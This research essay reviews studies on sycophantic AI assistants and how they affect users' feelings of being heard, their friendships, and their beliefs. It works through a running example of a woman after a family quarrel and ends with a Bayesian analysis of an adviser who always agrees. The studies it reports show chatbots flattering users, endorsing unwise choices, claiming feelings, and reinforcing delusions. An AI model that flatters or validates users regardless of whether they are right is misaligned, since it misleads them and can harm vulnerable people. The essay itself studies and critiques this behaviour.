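*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested the effect of who wrote a reply separately from the effect of who the recipient believed wrote it. Participants received a reply written by either a person or an AI, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which it was. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Outside raters thought the AI was more disciplined about offering emotional support, whereas people were quicker to make practical suggestions.

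These two effects work against each other, and in ordinary life the label is accurate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when Yin's participants knew the true source, they felt equally heard by AI and by humans. This suggests the woman would feel about as well understood by an assistant as by a person writing to her, because the assistant's better wording would offset the effect of knowing it came from an assistant. However, the person in this experiment was again not her friend.

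Later experiments mostly support the result. In Rubin and colleagues' *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), 6,282 people in nine studies described emotional situations and received AI-written replies labeled as human or AI. People found the replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, as the theory of responsiveness would predict. Even when replies were labeled as human, people who suspected that an AI had helped write them felt less supported.

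*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared a chatbot's answers to medical questions with physicians' answers. The actual source and the believed source independently affected how empathic an answer seemed. People gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers they believed a physician had written.

At least one study, on relationship advice, found a contrary result. Participants in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) preferred AI-written advice to human-written advice regardless of how it was labelled. But 31% of them failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may not have taken in the label.

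Study 2b and the research on feeling heard can be reconciled if people judge a response and its source separately. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that they do, and that revealing an AI's involvement changes only their judgement of the source. Whether someone is persuaded that she was right may depend mostly on the response, while whether she feels cared for also depends on the source. For feeling understood, then, the answer to the source test is yes. But the difference is mostly reassuring, because the same comforting words have less effect when people know they come from an AI.

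Experiments that assign people to an AI may overstate this weakness for actual users. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that most people prefer a human when they can choose, even though they rate the AI's replies higher. People who take a quarrel to an assistant have made the opposite choice, at least on that occasion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found an advantage for AI support only among people who had chosen it.

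### How the label changes the conversation

In study 2b the text was fixed, so participants' beliefs about the source could not affect what they heard next, as they can in a real conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 university students spent 15 minutes trading answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance by other students or by a language model playing invented students. When participants believed they were talking to a person, the model's answers to the more emotional questions created more closeness than the real students' answers. Those who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close and wrote shorter answers, though some closeness still developed.

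The model's advantage seems to have come from including more personal details in its answers, which it had to invent. Assistants don't normally tell users about their student days, so the result probably overstates how close people would feel to one. The shorter answers are more relevant here, because if the woman writes less to an assistant than she would to a friend, it has less information to work with, and she may never mention the remark in front of the guests.

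Other evidence suggests that she might be more candid with it. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor slights, such as a rude comment. In two of them, participants imagined an incident and received support they believed came from either an AI or a human. Those who believed it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged and reported better well-being, whether the human was a stranger or a co-worker. A third study found the same pattern in real interactions. Raveendhran and Foulk think this is because people don't expect an AI to have the feelings or social motives that make another person's bad opinion hurt. People also expect little empathy from an AI, so they are pleasantly surprised by what they get.

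This is a source effect in the AI's favour, and in a family quarrel it may matter more than the small loss of comfort from the label. The woman could admit to an assistant that she had been rehearsing the remark since the soup, which she might not tell a friend who will see her sister at Christmas. An assistant willing to correct her could make good use of that admission, but a sycophantic one would probably excuse her. Raveendhran and Foulk measured feelings straight after the exchange, and their participants had been the targets of rudeness. Nobody has yet tested whether people at fault who feel less judged by an AI become more or less willing to apologise.

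## What changes when an agreeable listener is always available?

Suppose the woman is still awake at two in the morning after the birthday dinner. Her friend is asleep, so nobody can tell her she was right until breakfast, when she may have cooled down. If she rings every evening for a week, the friend will tire of the subject or want to talk about her own divorce. The friend also hears about only some of her problems. The woman talks to colleagues about work and to her brother about money, so no one person can approve of everything she does.

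Even a completely loyal friend can give only so much agreement, because friends need sleep, tire of repetition and have problems of their own. These limits have little to do with honesty, and an assistant doesn't share them. It replies at two in the morning, and as fully the ninth time as the first. A user can also talk to it about family, work and money in a single night.

Removing the limits could affect the woman in three ways. She may hear more agreement in total, because she talks to the assistant as well as to her friend. She may ring her friend less, so the assistant's replies replace what the friend would have said. Or she may ring just as often but find her friend slow to understand, because she now judges her friend against the assistant. Researchers can detect the first two effects by recording whom people talk to and for how long. The third is harder to detect, since that record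 would look the same as before.

### What people want from friends and get from an assistant

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report five studies that looked for such effects in 3,075 American participants. The AI was always a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version agreed with participants and supported their reasoning, while a neutral version presented several points of view without taking a side.

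In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a situation with the agreeing or the neutral version and rated the support they received. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (d).

| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Received more from the agreeing AI than from the neutral one |
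|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about the next step) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People wanted care and validation mainly from those close to them, and these were the kinds of support that an assistant's agreement increased most. The agreeing assistant was no better than the neutral one at giving practical advice. An agreeable assistant therefore competes with friends in providing the support people most want from them. But the second study compared two assistants, so it doesn't show that either gives as much support as a friend does.

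In the third study, 592 people named the confidant they would normally consult about a problem, then discussed the problem with one of the two versions of the AI. Those who had talked to the agreeing version expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who had talked to the agreeing version would expect the greater effort about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI's agreement made no difference.

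Nobody checked whether the participants later called their confidants, or how those calls went. Feeling that one has talked enough can also be good. Schoolgirls who repeatedly went over their problems with friends became more depressed, and a woman who feels she has talked enough might finally go to sleep. The study also had no group that talked to a person first. An hour on the phone with a loyal friend might leave the woman just as reluctant to explain the whole dinner again to an honest friend.

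### Three weeks of agreement

To see whether such effects last, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 adults, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned participants to the agreeing version, the neutral version, a challenging version that questioned their views and offered counterarguments, or no AI. People in the three AI groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

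The topics included ending a friendship, refusing to help someone and neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm because the participant had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise.

Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to close friends and family. They still preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the agreeing group than in the neutral group. The table compares the two groups on this and other measures.

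| Measure | Agreeing group compared with neutral group (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over AI as advisers | 0.19 weaker | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
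| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the people one knows | 0.11 higher | No |

Satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the agreeing group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the result is better evidence that the AI changed people's standard for social life than that it replaced time with others. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the agreeing group. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

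That analysis can't show that the comparison with the AI caused the dissatisfaction, because the researchers did not manipulate how understood people felt. Someone having a bad month with her friends will probably feel less understood by them and also enjoy their company less. If comparison with the AI raised people's standards, their friends should also seem less understanding, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

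The agreeing AI could also have lowered satisfaction by turning people against each other. If an assistant keeps telling the woman that her sister was in the wrong, she may enjoy family dinners less. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional study with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeing version blamed the other person no more than those given the neutral version, and were no worse at taking the other person's point of view.

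This is surprising because, in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, agreement made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. Their comparison group heard disapproval instead of neutral replies, which may explain much of the contrast. The two sets of experiments also measured different things. The woman can become surer that her remark was fair without blaming her sister any more for being late. One conversation may also be too little to turn someone against a sister.

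The trial is probably better evidence about heavy validation in risky situations than about an ordinary week with an assistant. The topics gave the agreeing version many opportunities to endorse bad ideas, and its advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions'. The neutral version was unusual too, because a second step removed any validating language left in its replies. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the experiments ran, between January and April 2026. Still, as the researchers point out, an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation could matter if it reached hundreds of millions of users.

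### Compared with no AI at all

The group without AI matters most for judging whether AI adds risk, but the paper's main text gives no results for it. Its members completed only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked advice preferences and social satisfaction through weekly surveys, so comparisons with this group may not settle either of the main findings.

The trial therefore measures how the effects of an agreeing AI differ from those of a neutral one, but not how either compares with having no AI conversations. If talking to the neutral version made people more satisfied with their friends, the agreeing version may have done so too, but by less. If the neutral version made them less satisfied, the agreeing version reduced their satisfaction by more than 0.19 points.

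Another trial did use a comparison without AI. For 21 days, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot on the Replika app or playing word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, so any added risk to them was too small for the trial to detect. People who thought of the chatbot as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the researchers didn't assign people to see it that way, so this view may not have caused the difference.

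Other trials found signs of replacement but had no such comparison. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Over the week, users of two of the three versions became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The researchers had not told these chatbots to be sycophantic, so regular use of an assistant may have this effect even when it isn't unusually agreeable. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so people may simply have answered differently the second time.

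*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end they were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much it contributed to either change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, and they may have been the ones who liked it or had the time.

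Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it than the others. This pattern would appear if ChatGPT were crowding out friends, but equally if people with empty evenings were using it to fill the time.

Even clear evidence that AI assistants replace friends would not show how much harm this does, because the harm depends on whether those friends simply took the person's side or were honest with them.

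### What the extra conversations are worth

An always-available listener might be worth having even if it replaces some human company, provided it gives people what that company would. Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues tested this with 296 first-semester students (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, UBC, 2026). Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

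Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam, the chatbot, did no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners and left students in a better mood than journaling did. When the study ended, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the habit.

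Li suspects that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it. With a chatbot, she told the university, "you never have the chance to give something back". Students more often responded in kind to a person than to Sam. If Li is right, the friend who interrupts the woman to talk about her own divorce is helping her in a way that a listener that never needs a turn can't. But the experiment didn't test this explanation separately. A fellow student is also someone to sit with in a lecture, and the prospect of a new friend could have reduced loneliness on its own.

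Talking to an assistant about personal problems has not produced lasting gains in well-being either. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British participants a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Both groups had used a chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether either was better off than people who had talked to nobody. It does suggest that people act on an assistant's advice after a single conversation, which makes repeated conversations more consequential.

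Having more conversations might also make people want more of them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the model behaved like a friend by directly adjusting its internal workings. The friendlier versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and took a personal interest in the user. Agreeable assistants often have the same manner, though being friendly is not the same as agreeing.

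In the first session, people found the friendly versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended rose over the month, and it rose faster with the friendly versions. The researchers classified 23% of participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less. Noisy ratings would put some people in that group by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The friendly versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

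Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, while participants in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt slightly more understood. The models behaved differently and the questions differed, so both results may be right. But it is unclear whether a friend's company would seem increasingly worse than an assistant's, or whether the assistant's appeal would wear off first.

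### Which assistant people choose

The fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues gave people the choice that users of adjustable assistants have. Each of 500 participants had short conversations with the agreeing, neutral and challenging versions, without being told which was which, and then said which they would most like to continue with. The agreeing version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times those expected by chance. The equivalent figure in the older experiments on agreeable reading was 1.92, so the preference looks only a little stronger.

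People who chose the agreeing version of the assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective. People may therefore be able to recognise an agreeable assistant when they can compare it with others, even if they call it objective when they use it on its own.

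Each conversation lasted only three turns, so the study measured first impressions. The month-long trial suggests that people will enjoy a friendly assistant less over time than their first impressions indicate, and not every experiment has found a demand for sycophancy. Nearly half the participants in the three-turn study preferred something else. Offering a choice of styles would give those people an alternative, but it would not stop the majority from choosing an agreeable assistant.

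### People with nobody else to ask

All this depends on the woman having a friend to ring. Some people have no such friend, perhaps because they have moved to a new city, outlived their friends, or quarrelled with the only person they confided in. Others have friends but cannot discuss a particular problem with them. Phang and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, who on average leaned towards agreeing that they could tell it things they did not feel comfortable sharing with other people.

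For someone in that position, the proper comparison is between an assistant and nothing. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) made this comparison in an experiment where participants spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, another person or YouTube, or did nothing. The chatbots reduced loneliness, at least over that short period. Li's experiment found no lasting reduction after two weeks, but its participants were first-year students, who have plenty of chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly.

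The risk of replacement is also lower for isolated people, who have few conversations to replace. But an assistant could still make them less inclined to look for company. They may also consult only the assistant about a bad decision, so nobody else will object if it approves. A widower who asks whether to cut off his son could benefit more than the woman from getting an answer at midnight, but a sycophantic answer could also do him more harm.

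Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophancy affected people with weaker social networks more strongly and found no sign that it did, but their sample resembled the general population, so it probably included few people who had nobody. After three weeks, emotional well-being did not differ measurably between users of the agreeing, neutral and challenging versions. This suggests that an assistant for isolated people could always be available without always agreeing, though they would probably feel less understood by it, and some might stop using it.

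### Is constant availability outside the human range?

The case that an assistant passes the range test is stronger for its availability than for its agreement. No person can listen at every hour, every day, to any number of retellings. Assistants have limits too, such as outages and caps on free use, but they come much closer.

A group of people can be available for more of the day than any one friend. A crisis line answers at night, and a group chat with members in London and Sydney nearly always has someone awake. A king could keep attendants in shifts to agree with him around the clock. But crisis lines have to keep time for other callers, group chats can fall silent when people are bored, and even attendants get tired by the end of a shift. An assistant passes the range test if the standard is a single listener who is always there and never tires. If the standard is only that someone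 agreeable can be found at any hour, a few very powerful people have already had that.

However, the experiments show almost nothing about what happens when a listener is available more than a person could be. Twelve conversations in three weeks, or five minutes a day for a month, is no more than a good friend might provide. The heaviest users in the ChatGPT trial chose to go well past the required amount, and they may have been lonely before they did. A direct test would give everyone the same assistant and randomly switch it off between midnight and six for half of them. Researchers could then see whether people who lose those hours ring a friend in the morning, and whether they see the quarrel differently by then.

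## What does it add that the assistant adapts to one person in private?

After a month of late-night conversations, the woman's assistant may hold a lot of information about her. Its notes might say that her sister is always late and that her family takes her for granted, because she told it so. Her friends have heard the same complaints, but they knew her before the quarrel, and some of them know her sister. The assistant could tailor its agreement to her more closely each week, and nobody else would hear it.

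### Four depths of personalization

Assistants can adapt to a person using very different amounts of information. The table compares four levels of personalization with people who would know about as much about that person.

| What the assistant uses | Human counterpart | What the assistant adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views stated in one message | A stranger | Wide reading about family quarrels | Her face and tone of voice |
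| The whole conversation | A listener | Every word she has written so far | The hesitations a listener would notice |
| Notes from earlier conversations | An old friend | Details a friend would forget | Memories that did not come from her |
| Files and email | A spouse | Years of messages, searchable in seconds | Whatever happened at home and nobody wrote down |

If the woman writes "I think my sister was selfish", an assistant with no other information may lean towards agreeing, as a polite stranger on a train might. Over a longer conversation, it can adjust to her mood and to the objections she has already rejected. With notes from earlier conversations, it can start where she left off, as an old friend would. But the old friend has seen the sisters together and may know that the woman tends to leave things out.

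Access to files or email could make an assistant less one-sided. Her inbox might contain a message from her sister about the car, which the assistant could point out even if she had never opened it. But it might instead contain ten years of complaints about the sister, which could make the assistant more one-sided. Some companies already use this kind of material. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can use a person's search history and that Meta's app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody seems to have tested whether such access makes assistants more sycophantic. Researchers have focused on conversations, profiles and saved notes.

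### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Jain and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 American students, who for two weeks asked the researchers' chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending it 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had condemned. The models answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile, a short summary of the student drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong.

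| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

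In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from, possibly because the researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalize the answer. Other results also suggest that much of the extra agreement was not tailored to anybody. Unrelated conversations, containing nothing about the student, raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Where the researchers checked how accurately a model had judged a student's personality, greater accuracy was not associated with more agreeable advice.

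The students also rated how closely explanations of government policy from two of the models matched their own views. Here, having the conversation history made no difference on average, but the explanations came closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views correctly. Apparently, a model needs little information about a person to flatter them, but it has to infer their politics correctly to reflect their views.

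A larger test found that agreement did depend on whether the profile matched the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages from invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference. The researchers wrote each message to elicit agreement with that particular user, which may be why the right profile mattered more here than in the students' everyday conflicts. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

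Personal information about a user can make a model more likely to disagree with them. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users, including their age, work and personality. The models then offered more emotional validation. They also challenged the user's view of the problem more often on open advice questions, and were no more likely to excuse the user in Reddit quarrels. They became more open to the user's position only in debates.

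These descriptions covered temperament and circumstances, whereas memory profiles can also include opinions, which might partly explain why the studies disagree. A note that the woman is anxious about her standing in the family gives an assistant a reason to question her account of the dinner, but a note that her sister is selfish gives it a reason to accept that account.

### What the notes leave out

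Memory also depends on what the software saves. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had AI programs play users who explained a mistaken belief to an assistant. Three commercial memory systems turned the conversations into notes. A model then received the notes and a question on which the mistaken belief pointed to the wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model that could answer correctly without any background switched to the user's answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. People strongly agree on the right answers to the moral questions.

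| Background given to GPT-5.2 | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes made by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes made by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes made by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The notes did more damage than the conversations because they tended to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's objections. With Mem0, models switched their answers on about 42% of the moral questions when the assistant had criticised the user's mistake, and about 44% when the assistant had supported it. The figure fell to 7% if the user had admitted the mistake.

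Suppose the assistant tells the woman in March that her remark was unkind, and she disagrees. By April its notes may record only that her sister ruined the dinner. A friend who had told her off would probably remember doing so, and might be less likely to take her side next time.

Developers could correct this fault in how the systems take notes. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said, GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%. But when the user's belief was correct, notes often led a model that had been wrong to the right answer.

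A memory system can also fail by confirming things that are not in its notes, which *OP-Bench* (2026) calls memory-level sycophancy. If the woman writes "as I told you, she did the same last Christmas" but never mentioned it before, a sycophantic assistant may go along with her, whereas an old friend might say that she hadn't told them.

Some assistants decide what to save. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never right. The assistant saves this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a guide to help clients clear a cluttered room, and the assistant tells the clients to catalogue and keep everything.

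Mao and colleagues tested 16 models on such tasks, half of them based on personal dilemmas from an advice forum. Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68% of runs if the assistant had saved it, and in 36% if it had not. In 39% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a fact. The newest models from four developers did better overall, but they still relied on the claim in 41% of runs if they had saved it, compared with 17% if they had not. The assistants may have saved the claims they were readier to accept anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of saving, but the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task. In one model, taking the claim back in conversation helped less than asking the assistant to change its note.

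In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models when stored beliefs could bias an answer. But they searched for combinations of memories and questions likely to cause failure, and they failed a model if one of its three answers was bad, so we can infer little from the figure about ordinary use. Their test of a remedy is more informative. Giving the models only the memories most similar to the question cut the average failure rate for sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. An assistant that worked this way would flatter the woman less, but she would have to explain her family again each time.

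### What privacy removes

A group chat includes several people, even if they all like the woman and resemble her. Typical friends agree on about 67% of evenly divisive political questions. If four friends each had the same chance of agreeing with her about the dinner, and judged it independently, all four would take her side only about a fifth of the time (0.67⁴ = 0.20). Real friends influence one another and often keep quiet, so she would hear fewer objections than this suggests. But any one of them could still tell her that the remark went too far, and one may have been at the dinner or may like the sister.

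An assistant's flattery also lacks the audience that flattery between people often has, so Du and colleagues argue that it mainly affects how users see themselves. Developers may be able to read the conversation later, but they aren't there to react as it happens. The argument is theoretical, and the paper has no data on whether people believe flattery less when others are listening. An audience can also make matters worse. For example, spending half an hour with people from their own party made supporters more hostile to the other side.

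The adaptation is also mostly one-way. The woman may have to choose her words because her friend gets on well with her sister, but she doesn't have to do that with an assistant. Du and colleagues think human flatterers go further in one respect, though. A skilled flatterer steers the conversation towards subjects that invite praise, whereas an assistant usually waits for the user to state a view before agreeing with it.

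Calling a friend is private too, but the friend is a witness to the conversation. She may decide the next day that she agreed too quickly, or mention the call to someone who knows about the car. If the woman is still complaining in June, the friend can point out that she was saying the same thing in March.

### Conversations that ended in delusion

Some people have talked to chatbots at great length and come to believe things that are untrue. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the records of 19 such people, which contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half the records involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

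The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and had an AI model apply them to every message. Its labels matched the majority of human raters on 78% of the messages they checked, though agreement was poor for some codes. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, a broad category that includes summarising what the user has just written, which good listeners also do. It is more telling that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages gave the user or their ideas grand significance. In one, the chatbot called an idea "the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

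All 19 users wrote as though the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the records the chatbot claimed to have feelings or awareness. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became about seven times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is only a correlation, as people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely both to write such messages and to keep talking.

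Some users also built a memory for the chatbot by hand. One asked for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then kept revising it and pasting it into new conversations that could otherwise have started fresh.

The codes also include the chatbot dismissing evidence against a cherished idea and telling users that it understood them better than other people did. The second behavior is closer than simple agreement to Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber, because it gives users a reason to trust other people less.

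The study cannot show how common such cases are. The users volunteered because they believed that a chatbot had harmed them, or came through an organisation that supports such people, and the researchers excluded records without signs of delusion. They did not compare these users with ordinary users, so even the frequent behaviours may not be unique to these conversations. About four in five conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model. Moore and colleagues also mention a large review of psychiatrists' case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. That shows that there are cases outside the support group, but not how common they are among users. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of mental health problems, but such a figure would include people who were ill before they used the chatbot.

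### When two people share a delusion

Human company can do this too. In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, a delusion shared by two people. Typically one person develops the delusion and someone close to them comes to believe it, often a relative in the same household who sees few other people. Once the two live apart, the second person sometimes gives up the belief, while the first usually needs treatment.

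Dohnány and colleagues borrowed the term for chatbots. In both cases, two parties elaborate an idea while nobody else is there to question it. It is less clear which party starts the delusion and which adopts it. The chatbot has no illness to pass on, which suggests that the user starts it. But the chatbots in the logs also contributed material, such as claims to be conscious, that could have turned a vague idea into a conviction. The answer matters for treatment, because a user who adopted the delusion from the chatbot might recover simply by stopping the conversations.

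Cases involving a chatbot can also begin more easily than cases between people. Someone with a strange new belief has to find another person who will accept it, and most friends would object or call a doctor. A chatbot that goes along with the belief is much easier to find, and the family the user lives with may not know what it is saying.

It is still unknown whether personalized agreement changes ordinary users more than agreement that isn't personalized. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people came to feel more understood by an assistant that had no memory. Memory can change what models write, but the students whose histories Jain and colleagues used never received the resulting advice about quarrels. In rare cases, long private conversations have accompanied a break with reality, but these cases do not establish how often the chatbot was the cause.

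Assistants do not pass the range test on adaptation. They can store more of what a person has written than any spouse could remember, but having more information has not reliably made them agree more. Complete agreement about something false also already occurs between people who share a delusion.

The missing-check test is a closer call. Even the most private human conversation includes a second person, who can have doubts later or talk to somebody else. But in *folie à deux* the second person shares the delusion, so they provide no check. Assistants also have weak substitutes for a witness. Users can show a reply to a friend, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would pass some conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. So on a strict reading the test is not met. However, a reviewer is unlikely to read about a birthday dinner, and the woman's friends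 will hear what the assistant told her only if she tells them.

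## What is agreement worth from an adviser who always agrees?

Suppose the woman has asked her assistant about the dinner on five evenings, and each time it has told her she was right. Those five answers are evidence that she was right only if the assistant agrees more readily with people who are right than with people who are wrong.

Probability theory expresses this with a likelihood ratio:

P(adviser agrees | she is right) / P(adviser agrees | she is wrong),

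where the upright bar means "given that". Multiplying her original odds of being right by this ratio gives her new odds.

If there is a right answer about the remark, the woman might start with a 50% chance of being right. Suppose a friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong. The friend's agreement is then 1.6 times as likely if she is right, so it raises the probability that she is right to 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. An assistant that always agrees is equally likely to agree whether she is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 50% however often she asks.

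She would be wrong to treat the assistant's five agreements as if they came from five friends who each made up their own mind. Agreement from five such friends would multiply her odds by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, and raise her probability to 91%. She can make the same mistake with people. If one friend decides that she was right and four others repeat it without thinking it through, she has only the first friend's judgement to go on.

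| What she hears | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she was right |
|---|---|---|
| One friend agrees | 1.6 | 62% |
| One friend disagrees | 0.4 | 29% |
| Five friends agree independently | 10.5 | 91% |
| Five friends agree, four of them repeating the first | 1.6 | 62% |
| The assistant agrees, once or five times | 1 | 50% |

Few advisers always agree. A very loyal friend might agree with someone 99% of the time when that person is right and 95% of the time when that person is wrong. If the person starts out 50% confident of being right, the friend's agreement should raise that confidence only to 51%, but an objection should lower it to 17%. The rare objection is therefore far more informative than the usual support.

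Real assistants vary too. DeepSeek's developer version cleared both parties in 82% of quarrels. If exactly one party was right each time, it sided with the person in the wrong in at least 82% of them. Its ratio was therefore at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2, and its agreement could raise the woman's confidence that she was right to no more than 55%. The website version cleared both parties in 43% of quarrels, so its ratio could be as high as 2.3, which is higher than the friend's.

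### Counting one voice several times

Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells the example and adds that two different newspapers relying on the same wire report are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but worse than two newspapers that investigated separately.

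The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so even a thousand of them add nothing to his own opinion. The same is true of followers who repeat only 40% of his beliefs, if they are as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". An always-agreeing assistant is a non-discriminating reflector of its user, so if the woman adds its opinion to her own, she counts her own twice.

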